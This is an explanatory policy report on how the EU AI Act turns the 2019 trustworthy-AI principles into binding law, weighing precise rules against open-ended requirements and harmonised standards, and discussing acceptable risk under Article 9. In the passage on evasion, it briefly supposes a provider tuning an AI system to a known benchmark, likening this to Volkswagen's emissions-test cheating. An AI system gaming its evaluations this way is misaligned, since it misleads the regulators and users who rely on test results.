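# Turning the EU's trustworthy-AI principles into enforceable law: prescriptive rules and technical standards compared

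## The EU's principles for trustworthy AI and the AI Act

"Trustworthy AI" is the European Union's term for artificial intelligence that complies with the law, respects ethical principles and works reliably. An expert group set out the idea in non-binding guidelines in 2019. In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, a regulation that applies directly in every member state and is enforced with fines. The Act turned many of the experts' recommendations into legal obligations, but much of its wording is still broad. Companies that sell certain AI systems will have to make them appropriately accurate, robust and open to human oversight, and private standards bodies will write the documents that define much of what "appropriately" means.

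### The 2019 Guidelines

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and oversees their application, set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018. Its 52 members came from universities, companies, trade unions, consumer organisations and other civil society groups. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group at the Commission, describes its work in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The group met nine times in about nine months and published a draft in December 2018 that drew over 500 comments. It aimed for consensus, with voting as a last resort. The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI came out on 8 April 2019.

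The document moves from the abstract to the concrete. It starts from four ethical principles, which the group derived from fundamental rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (roughly, that people can find out how a system works and why it produced a given result). From these the group drew seven "key requirements". In condensed form, following the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), they are:

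- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and someone properly supervises the system.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate and reliable, with a fallback plan if something goes wrong.
- Privacy and data governance: personal data stay protected, and the data have adequate quality and integrity.
- Transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system, what it can do, and how it reached its decisions.
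- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible regardless of disability.
- Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits people, including future generations, and is environmentally sustainable.
- Accountability: someone answers for the outcomes, auditors can examine the system, and people can obtain redress.

A third chapter turned these into questions that a developer could work through. The group had wanted to test the questions on real cases before publishing them, but the deadline left no time, so it tested them afterwards, in the second half of 2019. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). The group presented the revised list on 17 July 2020 as a document and a web tool.

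The Guidelines were not legally binding. Expert groups of this kind cannot make binding rules, as Smuha points out, and the Commission had in any case asked for voluntary guidance. No authority could therefore inspect a company for compliance or fine it for ignoring the Guidelines. The self-assessment list was also voluntary. *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020), a post on the legal blog Inside Global Tech, noted that organisations could add or skip items as they saw fit, and that no certification scheme existed through which a company could show that it had followed the list.

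The content of the Guidelines would also have been hard to enforce, even if they had been legally binding. An inspector enforcing "avoid unfair bias" would first need to know which differences in treatment are unfair. The experts had to work at a common language, since, as Smuha mentions, "bias" means different things to computer scientists and ethicists. Broad terms presumably made it easier for 52 people to sign the same text. Even the strictest passage in the Guidelines, which advises against proceeding with a system in its current form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, leaves the company to judge what is acceptable.

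Some critics suspected "ethics-washing", the use of voluntary principles to prevent binding law. But in its policy recommendations of June 2019, the group urged EU institutions to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives, which suggests that it did not intend to prevent such law. Ursula von der Leyen also promised legislation shortly before she became Commission president, and the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021.

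### The AI Act in outline

The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Smuha writes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators elsewhere had mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, whereas the EU opted for binding rules. The Act's preamble cites the seven requirements of 2019 as non-binding principles. They are legally binding only where the Act's articles incorporate them, and the articles do so unevenly.

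Most obligations fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. How much a provider must do depends on the risk, which the European Commission's *AI Act* overview divides into four levels.

The top risk tier consists of nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. In 2026 the EU added the ninth, which bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

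The next level covers high-risk AI systems, which fall into two groups. The first consists of systems for uses listed in Annex III to the Act, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams, assessing creditworthiness and identifying people remotely by their biometric data. The second consists of systems that are regulated products, such as medical devices, or safety components of them. These can be classed as high-risk where existing legislation on the product provides for an outside check. High-risk systems must meet the Act's main requirements, on matters such as risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Before sale or use, they go through a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet those requirements. The provider sometimes carries out the assessment alone and sometimes needs a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated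 for the task.

Limited-risk systems are subject to disclosure duties. For example, providers must ensure that people are told they are talking to a machine, and must mark the output of generative AI as artificial. All other systems, which make up most AI in use, are minimal-risk and carry hardly any duties under the Act.

General-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products, fit this scheme badly because the same model can be used in a spelling checker or a recruitment tool. The Act therefore covers them in a separate chapter. All providers must document their models, with some exceptions for open-source models, and providers of models that pose "systemic" risks have further duties. Companies may sign a code of practice drawn up under the Act and use it to show compliance.

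### Who does what

*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* describes two levels of oversight, one around the Commission and one in the member states. National authorities do most of the supervision of AI systems. Each member state appoints at least one market surveillance authority, which checks products already on the market and can order corrections and withdrawals and impose fines. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models, as the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* explains.

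Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office also supervises many AI systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the provider of the underlying model, and AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise AI systems in some sectors that have their own supervisors.

Several advisory bodies work alongside these two. The AI Board brings together the member states. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026) describes two more, a scientific panel of independent experts selected by the Commission and an advisory forum of companies, civil society and academics. According to FPF's *AI Governance Framework* (2024), a think-tank overview, a standards body has a permanent seat in that forum, along with the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity.

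CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC, its sister organisation for electrical engineering, have a joint committee called JTC 21 that writes the technical documents meant to support the Act. Both are private associations whose members are the national standards bodies, and they cannot inspect or fine anyone. The Commission asks them for documents and then decides whether to give those documents legal effect.

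### When the Act applies

The Act takes effect in stages. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, rescheduled the most important stages before they took effect. Sources give different adoption dates for this regulation, but the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, dates it 8 July 2026. Parliament had voted on it on 16 June and the Council of member states' governments on 29 June. It was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

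With these changes, which the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* takes into account, the main dates are:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy duty, first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Obligations for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | General date of application, including the disclosure duties |
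| 2 December 2026 | Ninth prohibition; marking duty for generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The deadline for the listed uses moved back by 16 months, and the deadline for the regulated products by 12. The legislators said this was because technical standards, other guidance and the national authorities were all late. As a result, in December 2026 the prohibitions and the duties for general-purpose models apply, but the requirements for high-risk systems, which incorporate most of the 2019 principles, are not yet binding.

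Some systems will stay outside those requirements even after the new dates. If a provider has lawfully put one unit of a given type and model on the market before the deadline, it may keep selling identical units without new obligations until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

### Two meanings of "standard"

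Lawyers and engineers use the word "standard" for different things, and the AI Act involves both. In legal theory, a standard is a vague norm that somebody has to interpret case by case, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Its counterpart is a rule, such as a limit of 50 kilometres per hour. In engineering, a standard is a document, such as the one that sets the dimensions of A4 paper.

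Both senses of "standard" are relevant to Article 15 of the Act, which requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. A legal theorist would call that provision a standard, while engineers would use the word for the JTC 21 documents on how to reach and measure that level. The claim that the EU regulates AI "through standards" is therefore true in either sense. A technical standard can also contain exact figures, in which case it functions as what a legal theorist would call a rule.

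From here on, this report calls vague legal norms open-ended requirements. An open-ended requirement is a binding provision that uses terms such as "appropriate" and gets its content when someone applies it. A prescriptive rule is a binding provision whose content is fixed before anyone acts, such as a ban, a number or a deadline. A principle is a broad aim, such as fairness or human oversight, without specifying which conduct satisfies it. By these definitions, the seven "requirements" of 2019 are principles.

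A technical standard is a document of specifications agreed in a standards body, and it is voluntary unless a law makes it mandatory. A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Its legal effect depends on citation, the publication of its reference in the Official Journal. After citation, a system that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers. Where harmonised standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission may adopt its own technical requirements, known as common specifications.

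Suppose a company wants to sell software that sorts job applications, and the software recommends men more often than women. Parliament and the Council could have written into the Act how large a gap is allowed. They could also leave JTC 21 to set the figure after the law is passed but before the software is sold. Or the company could judge for itself, and an authority or a court might disagree years later, after the software has already turned applicants away. The same choice arises for a system that fails under unusual conditions, and for most of the other aims on the 2019 list. In each case, the question is who should define terms such as "fair" or "robust", when, and in how much detail.

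## Precise rules and open-ended requirements in legal theory

Lawmakers had to choose between precise and open-ended norms long before AI existed. Lawyers and economists have studied this choice using examples such as speed limits, water pollution and bank capital, and much of their reasoning also applies to the AI Act. But private standards bodies write part of the Act's detail, a complication that most of the older literature leaves aside.

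### When a norm gets its content

Much of the later work builds on *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), an economic analysis by Louis Kaplow of Harvard Law School. Kaplow distinguishes rules from open-ended requirements, which he calls "standards", solely by whether the law gets its content before or after people act. A law on water pollution, for instance, could list the substances that nobody may release into the water supply. It could instead forbid the release of "hazardous substances" and leave a judge to decide, after a release, whether the substance was hazardous.

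The difference between precise rules and open-ended requirements is one of degree. A law can include a partial list, or criteria for what counts as hazardous, and each addition makes it more like a rule. A law can also work like a rule without being worded as one. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, imagines a law that forbids only "hazardous" releases, but everyone knows that judges will rely on a recent government study of which substances are dangerous. That law works almost exactly like a rule, because people can look up the answer before they act. The AI Act's open-ended requirements could come to work the same way if authorities and providers all use the same technical document.

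A law's level of detail, meaning how finely it distinguishes between kinds of conduct, is separate from its timing, though the two are easily confused. Kaplow disputes the common assumption that rules are crude and open-ended requirements subtle, because judges don't have time to consider everything. In an ordinary negligence case with modest stakes, nobody commissions extensive expert studies, whereas tax codes are far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if asked how much tax a person ought to pay. Both kinds of law can be simple or detailed. A speed limit can be one number for the whole country or vary with the road, the vehicle and the weather. A court applying "drive safely" can look at speed alone or also consider the brakes, the traffic and the driver's eyesight, but considering these extra factors improves driving only if drivers can predict how the court will treat them.

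Detailed laws take work to write, read and apply, but people can ignore the details that do not concern them. Most drivers never learn which routes lorries with dangerous chemicals may use, while hauliers who carry such chemicals every week do. Kaplow therefore considers high spending on compliance weak evidence that a law is too detailed, since it may mean that many people have found the distinctions worth learning.

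### Rules that catch too much or too little

A speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour exists to prevent accidents, but it also forbids driving at 60 on a straight, dry, empty road, which endangers hardly anyone. Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive when it forbids conduct that its purpose gives no reason to forbid. The limit is also under-inclusive, meaning that it fails to forbid conduct that it should, because it allows a driver to pass a school at 50 in thick fog. A requirement to "drive safely" avoids both problems in principle, but drivers have to guess what the police and the courts will later consider unsafe, and two courts may judge the same driving differently.

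Colin Diver, a legal scholar then at Boston University, examined this trade-off in his 1983 article *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*. He takes the example of an agency that must decide when airline pilots have to stop flying. The agency wants pilots to retire once the risk of keeping them costs society more than training a replacement. It could prohibit anyone from flying a commercial aircraft after their sixtieth birthday. It could bar anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident" from flying. Or it could publish long tables listing the combinations of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other values that disqualify a pilot.

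Diver compares the three versions on three qualities. A norm is transparent if its words have a clear and generally accepted meaning, accessible if people can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the results the lawmaker wanted. The age limit is very transparent, but it grounds many healthy pilots and lets some unfit ones fly. "Unreasonable risk" looks congruent, but people will interpret it differently. The tables may sort pilots accurately, but they are hard to use.

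Compromises tend to bring back the same problems. An exemption for pilots over 60 who are "reasonably healthy" is vague, while one for those who can lift 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but has little to do with flying. A vague norm can also be over- or under-inclusive in practice, because people misread it. More precise wording may therefore only replace mistakes by the people who apply the rule with mistakes by the person who drafts it.

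Diver compares versions of a rule by weighing together how well people comply, how many cases the rule gets wrong, and how much it costs to write and apply. The best degree of precision varies by provision, and Diver distrusts generalisations about it but expects some tendencies. Clear wording is most useful where violations are easy to hide, and where a large, scattered staff enforces the law. Flexible or very intricate wording is better where mistakes have serious consequences. Licensing criteria tend to be vaguer than prohibitions because officials who grant a licence have to predict something complicated.

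Diver also expects large bodies whose members disagree to prefer vague formulas, particularly if fewer people will work out the details later. The AI Act fits this description fairly well, since the European Parliament and 27 governments had to agree on its text, and a much smaller committee is working out many of the details. But the Act also needs clear wording, because its enforcement staff are scattered across authorities in 27 countries.

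### When a rule pays for itself

Kaplow's main argument is about costs. A rule is more expensive to write, because somebody must find out in advance which substances are dangerous and in what amounts. After that it is cheaper to use. Companies do not each have to investigate the question, and neither do the courts. The lawmaker pays the extra drafting cost once, while the saving recurs with every case. A simple inequality expresses the comparison. A rule is cheaper when

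number of cases > extra drafting cost ÷ saving per case.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a precise rule on the robustness of a class of AI systems costs €9 million more to draft than an open-ended requirement, because the drafters need studies, tests and long negotiations. Suppose also that the rule saves €45,000 per system, because the provider needs less legal advice and the authority needs less time to check the result. The rule is then cheaper overall if it covers more than 200 systems (€9 million divided by €45,000).

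"Cases" here means every system to which the rule applies, including those nobody inspects. A rule that thousands of companies follow may save a great deal of money even if it never appears in a court report. Kaplow's example is waste from dry cleaners and car workshops. These businesses are small and numerous and all dispose of the same few liquids, so it makes sense to tell them in advance how to do it. To write a rule for a chemical that hardly anyone uses, the lawmaker might pay for a study that nobody ever needs.

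Fast technical change weakens the case for rules because a rule that becomes obsolete sooner applies to fewer cases. If providers bring 100 systems a year to market, the rule has to stay valid for more than two years to save more than the extra cost of drafting it. If new techniques make it obsolete after 18 months, it will have covered 150 systems and saved €6.75 million, which is €2.25 million less than that extra cost. If it lasts five years, it will cover 500 systems and save €22.5 million.

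But Kaplow points out that lawmakers can revise a rule, so it can still be worth making when the field changes. If a revision costs €1.5 million and keeps the rule valid for another 18 months, the rule covers a total of 300 systems. It then saves €13.5 million and costs €10.5 million. Governments regularly revise tax and environmental rules. Fast change also makes it harder to predict how an open-ended requirement will be applied, so a rule may save more per case. Whether a rule is practical in a fast-moving field therefore depends a good deal on how quickly and cheaply lawmakers can amend it.

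A lawmaker could also wait and let the courts build up precedents, which slowly turn an open-ended requirement into a rule. Waiting is useful if it brings new information. Kaplow doubts that it often does, since a court learns only about the few disputes that reach it, and the lawmaker could have learned more from a study at the start. Until a court sets a precedent, everyone has to act without that guidance.

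### Errors, evasion and excessive caution

The inequality includes only the costs of drafting and applying the law. It omits the law's effects on behaviour, which may be more important. Some of these effects favour rules. When people can easily find out what the law requires, fewer of them give up harmless activities out of fear or engage in harmful ones because they wrongly believe they are allowed.

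Errors built into a rule reduce this saving. Suppose the robustness rule blocks some good systems and lets through some bad ones, and that on average this does €20,000 more damage per system than the mistakes people would make under an open-ended requirement. The saving per system falls to €25,000, and the rule now needs 360 systems to break even instead of 200. If the extra damage reaches €45,000, no number of systems is enough. Nobody has such figures for AI, so the formula is more useful for seeing which factors matter than for calculating an answer.

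People can also use a precise rule to work out how to get round it. Kaplow mentions that lawmakers may prefer some vagueness for this reason when dealing with tax evasion. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal in *From Principles to Rules*, a study of how to regulate the most capable AI systems. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the official test and kept their emissions low only while it lasted. A provider could similarly tune an AI system to a known benchmark. An inspector who could ask whether the system was robust in general would be harder to fool.

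Vague requirements can lead honest companies to take too much care or too little. Under negligence law, a little more care can make the difference between full liability and none, so people who do not know how much the law requires often take too much. Kaplow cites the suggestion that doctors order needless tests for fear of lawsuits. When uncertainty is very great, people may take too little care because they decide that more will not reliably protect them.

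### Costs that the regulator cannot see

So far the lawmaker could find out what a good rule would be by paying for enough research. Some information is not for sale, however. Companies usually know better than any authority what a safety measure would cost them, and they may have reasons not to tell. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, examine what follows from this with a mathematical model. (They use "standard" in Kaplow's sense.)

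The example is bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. More capital makes the whole banking system safer, but the bank bears the cost. The model has two levels of capital, high and low, and two kinds of bank. For one kind, the high level costs less than it is worth to the public, and for the other it costs more. The regulator knows the public benefit but not which kind each bank is, and has to set the same requirement for all of them.

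If the regulator uses a rule, it has to estimate the share of banks with low costs. Suppose high capital is worth €100 million per bank to the public and costs some banks €40 million and others €140 million (again invented figures). If 40% of the banks have low costs, the average cost is €100 million, the same as the benefit. The regulator should therefore require high capital if it believes the share is above 40%, and otherwise not require it. In general, the threshold is the high cost minus the benefit, divided by the high cost minus the low cost.

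Under an open-ended requirement, the regulator announces only that banks must take due care, and then watches what they do. Banks with low costs have more reason to raise their capital early and avoid an expensive correction later. If many do so, the regulator learns that low costs are common and can set the final requirement accordingly. The drawback is that some banks guess wrong, and either waste money by raising too much capital or have to raise more later.

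Large companies can exploit open-ended requirements. A single dominant bank may deliberately keep its capital low, knowing that the regulator will hesitate to demand a change once it has become very expensive. Kotowski and colleagues find that the regulator then does better to commit to a rule in advance. Many small banks cannot do this, since none has much influence on the outcome. Open-ended requirements therefore look best when the regulator is very unsure about costs, corrections are cheap and no company dominates the market.

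For AI, the result is mixed. Regulators know little about what safety measures cost, which favours open-ended requirements. But a provider that has to collect new data and retrain its system after an inspection faces a large correction, which favours precise rules. Strategic behaviour is a bigger worry with the most capable general-purpose models, which only a handful of companies build, than with recruitment software, which has many providers. The theoretical model behind these conclusions is very simple. It assumes that authorities enforce rules perfectly, and it leaves out the cost of research, which is central to Kaplow's analysis.

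### Principles-based regulation in practice

Financial regulators tried open-ended requirements on a large scale in the 2000s, under the name principles-based regulation. The best-known case was the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the United Kingdom's main financial regulator, which put more weight on broad duties such as treating customers fairly. These principles were binding, unlike the EU's ethical principles of 2019. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) describes the idea's popularity just before the financial crisis. The EU commissioner for financial services praised it, and the US Treasury secretary wanted something similar for American markets.

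Julia Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics, distinguishes four forms of principles-based regulation. A formal regime has principles in its rulebook but isn't run in their spirit. A substantive regime is run in that spirit without having the principles in its rulebook, and a full regime combines the two. In the polycentric form, people other than the regulator and the companies also help to work out what the principles mean. The AI Act resembles this last form because JTC 21 has such a role, although the documents it writes may turn out to be very specific.

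Black then describes seven paradoxes, ways in which principles can produce the opposite of what their supporters promise. The most relevant one for AI providers concerns compliance. Principles are supposed to leave companies free to find their own solutions, but a company that does not know what the authority will accept often copies other companies to be safe. Principles also let regulators act against conduct that nobody foresaw, but in practice regulators may interpret them cautiously, especially if politicians do not support tough enforcement.

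Principles have other paradoxical effects. A principle states the purpose of a provision plainly, which helps some readers, but lawyers may find it harder to interpret than a detailed rule. Principles can improve communication between regulators and companies in some ways and hinder it in others. They give more responsibility to compliance departments, which are often already weak and may be overwhelmed. They can encourage people to think about what is right, but they also push companies to calculate which breaches are worth worrying about. Principles can build trust between companies and regulators, but they work only if a good deal of trust already exists.

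Black thinks detailed rules do not necessarily avoid these problems. The FSA never gave them up, and its handbook still ran to several thousand pages. Black recommends combining the two, because detailed rules make principles more definite in some areas and principles stop companies from exploiting gaps in the rules. The FSA had strong powers of its own, and courts played little part in its enforcement, so its experience may not transfer well to systems in which many authorities and courts interpret the same words.

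Principles-based regulation received much of the blame for the financial crisis. Black (2010), in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, writes that its reputation suffered badly, but that detailed rules "did not fare much better". The crisis is therefore poor evidence for either approach, though it is evidence against the idea that regulators can set broad aims and then leave companies to pursue them on their own.

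### How specific, and specified by whom

Schuett and colleagues apply this literature to "frontier AI", the general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced capabilities of their time. They treat precision as a scale and look at each requirement separately, because a single law can contain both very vague and very exact ones. They also ask who should supply the detail, which can come from legislators, standards bodies, regulators or other executive bodies (in the EU mainly the Commission, through implementing and delegated acts).

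To decide the maximum specificity of a requirement, they ask how well people understand the risk, whether it is clear which conduct would reduce it, how important legal certainty is, and how far the companies' interests match the public's. To decide who should write the requirement, they compare the candidates' knowledge, interests and how quickly each can update the text. They also ask whether the body that delegates the work can supervise the body that does it. If industry dominates a standards body and the process is opaque, a regulator might prefer to keep the task, or at least the power to decide whether the finished document has legal effect.

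Schuett and colleagues apply this to nine safety practices from a 2023 British government paper. They argue that requirements to test for dangerous capabilities should stay open-ended for now, because the methods are new and developers know best how to draw out their own models' full capabilities. Reporting duties can already be quite specific, because it is fairly clear what governments need to know and companies have reasons to withhold it.

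They generally advise starting with binding principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and having regulators and independent experts closely monitor how developers comply. Meanwhile, governments should build their own expertise. As good practices emerge, the law should become more rule-like. Regulation can also move in the other direction. American nuclear regulators began with detailed rules and moved towards broader aims from the 1990s, after the rules had proved burdensome without preventing serious accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island.

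The advice rests on seven assumptions. Schuett and colleagues write only that a more rules-heavy approach "might be preferable" if someone contests them. The consequences in the right-hand column below are this report's inferences from the reasons they give for each assumption.

| Assumption | If it is wrong |
|---|---|
| People understand the risks poorly, and the risks change quickly | Rules go out of date less quickly, so regulators need less discretion |
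| Many safety practices are still new | Lawmakers can turn proven practices into rules |
| Developers are best placed to invent safety measures | Rules sacrifice less innovation, because others can supply it |
| Developers' interests differ from the public's | Developers need less supervision, and open-ended requirements become safer |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | Regulators can write good rules themselves |
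| Regulators are better at judging companies' practices than at writing rules | Rules gain if regulators can write them just as well, or if they cannot judge the practices either |
| Developers can cope with legal uncertainty | Legal certainty becomes more important, which favours rules |

The fourth assumption does not fit the general statement. If developers already wanted what the public wants, the law could leave them more freedom, not less. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that conflicting interests can support either approach, since one can argue that untrustworthy companies need exact instructions or that they would only look for loopholes in them. The sixth assumption matters a great deal because the plan depends on authorities that can tell a good safety argument from a bad one. An authority without that ability may achieve more with a crude rule it can check.

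These assumptions describe a few very rich companies at the technical frontier, so within the AI Act they best fit the chapter on general-purpose models. Even there, the strategic behaviour in the model by Kotowski and colleagues is a reason for caution. The assumptions fit high-risk systems less well, because providers of those systems include small companies that cannot easily bear years of legal uncertainty, and some of the risks, such as discrimination in hiring, have been known for decades. For many high-risk systems, the same framework supports more precise requirements.

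### Precision, timing and author

The Commission wants technical standards for AI to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and a standard that does so may be more exact than anything in the AI Act. It differs from the Act's prescriptive rules in who writes it and in being voluntary. A provider may ignore the standard and show in some other way that the system meets the law's requirements.

The EU is therefore deciding about three things at once: how exact the instructions are, when they become available, and who writes them.

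| | Precision | Timing | Author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive rule in the Act | Exact | When the legislators adopt the Act | Parliament and Council |
| Open-ended requirement alone | Vague until someone applies it | Case by case, often after the sale | The provider, then authorities and courts |
| Open-ended requirement with a harmonised standard | Vague law, often exact standard | After adoption of the Act, ideally before the sale | Standards bodies, at the Commission's request |
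| Open-ended requirement with common specifications | Vague law, often exact specifications | After adoption of the Act, ideally before the sale | The Commission |

These dimensions can vary separately. A court can set an exact threshold years after the event, and a committee can publish a document in advance that only requires companies to choose "suitable" measures. By Kaplow's test, an open-ended requirement with an exact harmonised standard works much like a rule for providers that follow the standard, but remains open-ended for those that don't.

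An article of the Act or a JTC 21 standard could set, in the same words, the same maximum gap between men and women for the software that sorts job applications. A provider whose software exceeded the gap would break the law if the limit were in the Act. If the limit were only in the standard, the provider could not rely on that standard for a presumption of conformity and would have to persuade the authority by other means that its software met the Act's requirements.

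## What the Act's open-ended requirements demand

A provider that has no harmonised standard to follow, or chooses not to use one, has to work from the text of the AI Act. For high-risk systems, the main provisions are Articles 9 to 15 and Article 17, which are fairly precise about what a provider must set up, such as a risk management system, technical documentation and automatic logs, but much vaguer about how well these have to work. An inspector can quickly establish whether a company has a risk management system, but has to use judgement to decide whether it covers every "reasonably foreseeable" risk. Araszkiewicz, Nalepa and Pałosz (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Act. Taking normative imbalances seriously*, warn that providers who fail to meet such requirements may face heavy fines.

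### Where the seven principles went

The Act does not specify which article implements which of the seven 2019 requirements, so any mapping involves some interpretation. The table below also includes a few provisions outside Articles 9 to 15 and 17 where they fill a gap. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work.

| 2019 requirement | Main binding provisions | What became narrower or stayed voluntary |
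|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14 (human oversight) | The wider aim of helping people make informed decisions has no article of its own, though the Act bans some manipulative systems |
| Technical robustness and safety | Articles 9 (risk management) and 15 (accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity) | Little, but the wording is open-ended |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10 (data) | Privacy remains mostly a matter for EU data protection law |
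| Transparency | Articles 11 (documentation), 12 (logs) and 13 (instructions); Article 50 (disclosure) | Article 13 information goes to deployers; the people affected can demand an explanation only of certain decisions (Article 86) |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10; Article 16 (accessibility) | The binding duties centre on data; inclusive design is a subject for voluntary codes |
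| Societal and environmental well-being | None of Articles 9 to 15 or 17 directly | Mostly the preamble and voluntary codes |
| Accountability | Articles 11, 12 and 17 (quality management) | People can complain to an authority (Article 85), but the Act gives them no right to compensation |

Of the trustworthy-AI principles, societal and environmental well-being lost the most in the final Act. Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, observe that the Act mentions protecting the environment, democracy and the rule of law, but its provisions mainly concern health, safety and fundamental rights. Parliament wanted significant environmental risk to count when deciding which systems are high-risk, but the final text leaves it out. The remaining environmental provisions are modest. Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct on environmental sustainability,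 Article 40 requires the Commission to request standards documents on saving energy, and providers of general-purpose models must document how much energy their models use.

Ho and Caals still say the risk management duty in Article 9 serves this principle, because it makes providers monitor a system's long-term effects. That is plausible for social harms that also violate someone's rights, but less so for energy use. A recruitment system that wasted enormous amounts of electricity would probably not breach any of Articles 9 to 15.

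### When is a risk acceptable?

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout a system's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are under normal use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. It must also consider what it learns after the sale. Under Article 9(5), the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after these measures, must be "judged to be acceptable" for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The paragraph does not specify who decides this or by what criteria. In practice the provider judges first, and an authority may disagree later.

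The Act is clearer about the order of the measures. Software that scores exams, for instance, might misread the handwriting of pupils with a motor disability. The provider must first try to remove or reduce the problem through design, "in as far as technically feasible", perhaps by training the model on more such handwriting. If any risk remains, the provider should add controls where appropriate, such as sending doubtful scripts to a human marker. It must also give schools the information they need and, where appropriate, training, but it cannot merely warn them about a problem it could feasibly fix.

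Almost any system could be made a little safer with more work, so the provider needs to know when to stop. Safety engineers often use the test "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. It requires further measures until the burden of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A provider may therefore have to adopt a measure even when its burden somewhat outweighs the safety benefit.

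Suppose, using invented figures, that the provider of a system for prioritising emergency patients could make three more design changes, costing €200,000, €800,000 and €8 million. Each would prevent harm worth €400,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test requires only the cheapest change. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, ALARP also requires the €800,000 change, because it costs less than €1.2 million. A duty to reduce risk as far as possible, whatever the cost, requires all three. Some risk managers demand a higher multiple for graver risks, and at a multiple of 20 ALARP would require the €8 million change too. The arithmetic is harder to apply to fundamental rights, because harms such as an unfair exam mark have no agreed monetary value.

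The Commission's 2021 draft of Article 9 took the strictest approach, requiring providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", a phrase that also appears in EU law on medical devices. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act*, describe the dispute over its meaning there. The international standard on risk management for medical devices had treated the phrase as similar to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Commission objected in 2010, and the standard's publisher, working with the Commission, later clarified that manufacturers selling in Europe had to reduce all risks without considering cost. The industry group for the bodies that certify devices then reported uncertainty about "where to stop reducing risk", and some consultants advised manufacturers to put their economic calculations in a separate document.

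The final Article 9 combines parts of several drafts. The phrase "technically feasible" comes from Parliament. The Council limited the article to risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or technical information. This limit was probably meant to avoid holding providers responsible for things outside their control, but read literally it also excludes grave risks that nobody can reasonably reduce. The legislators left out Parliament's proposals that the judgement of whether risks are acceptable be "reasonable" and that providers weigh safety measures against a system's benefits. They moved Parliament's reference to consulting experts and outside stakeholders to the preamble.

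It is therefore unclear whether a provider may refuse a measure because of its price. The €8 million change is technically feasible, which suggests that the provider must make it. But Article 9 refers to "appropriate" measures and an "appropriate balance" in implementing the requirements, and a provider could argue that these words allow it to consider cost. ALARP would be a sensible way to reconcile the two readings, but the Act does not mention it.

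### The debate over "reasonable"

Fraser and Bello y Villarino, writing before the Act's text was final, argue for a test of reasonableness. Negligence law in common-law countries offers a model, in which courts consider how likely and how severe the harm would be, what precautions would cost and how much they would reduce the activity's usefulness. For example, reducing an electrosurgical device's power below its effective level makes it safer but prevents surgeons from using it properly. Similarly, a triage system that refers every slightly doubtful case to a doctor misses fewer emergencies but may not save any time.

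The obvious objection is that providers would make these judgements about their own products, before sale and with money at stake. People can also disagree about how much each factor should count, and some critics of negligence law think the "reasonable person" standard merely disguises judges' preferences. A duty to reduce risk as far as possible at least signals that saving money does not excuse doing less.

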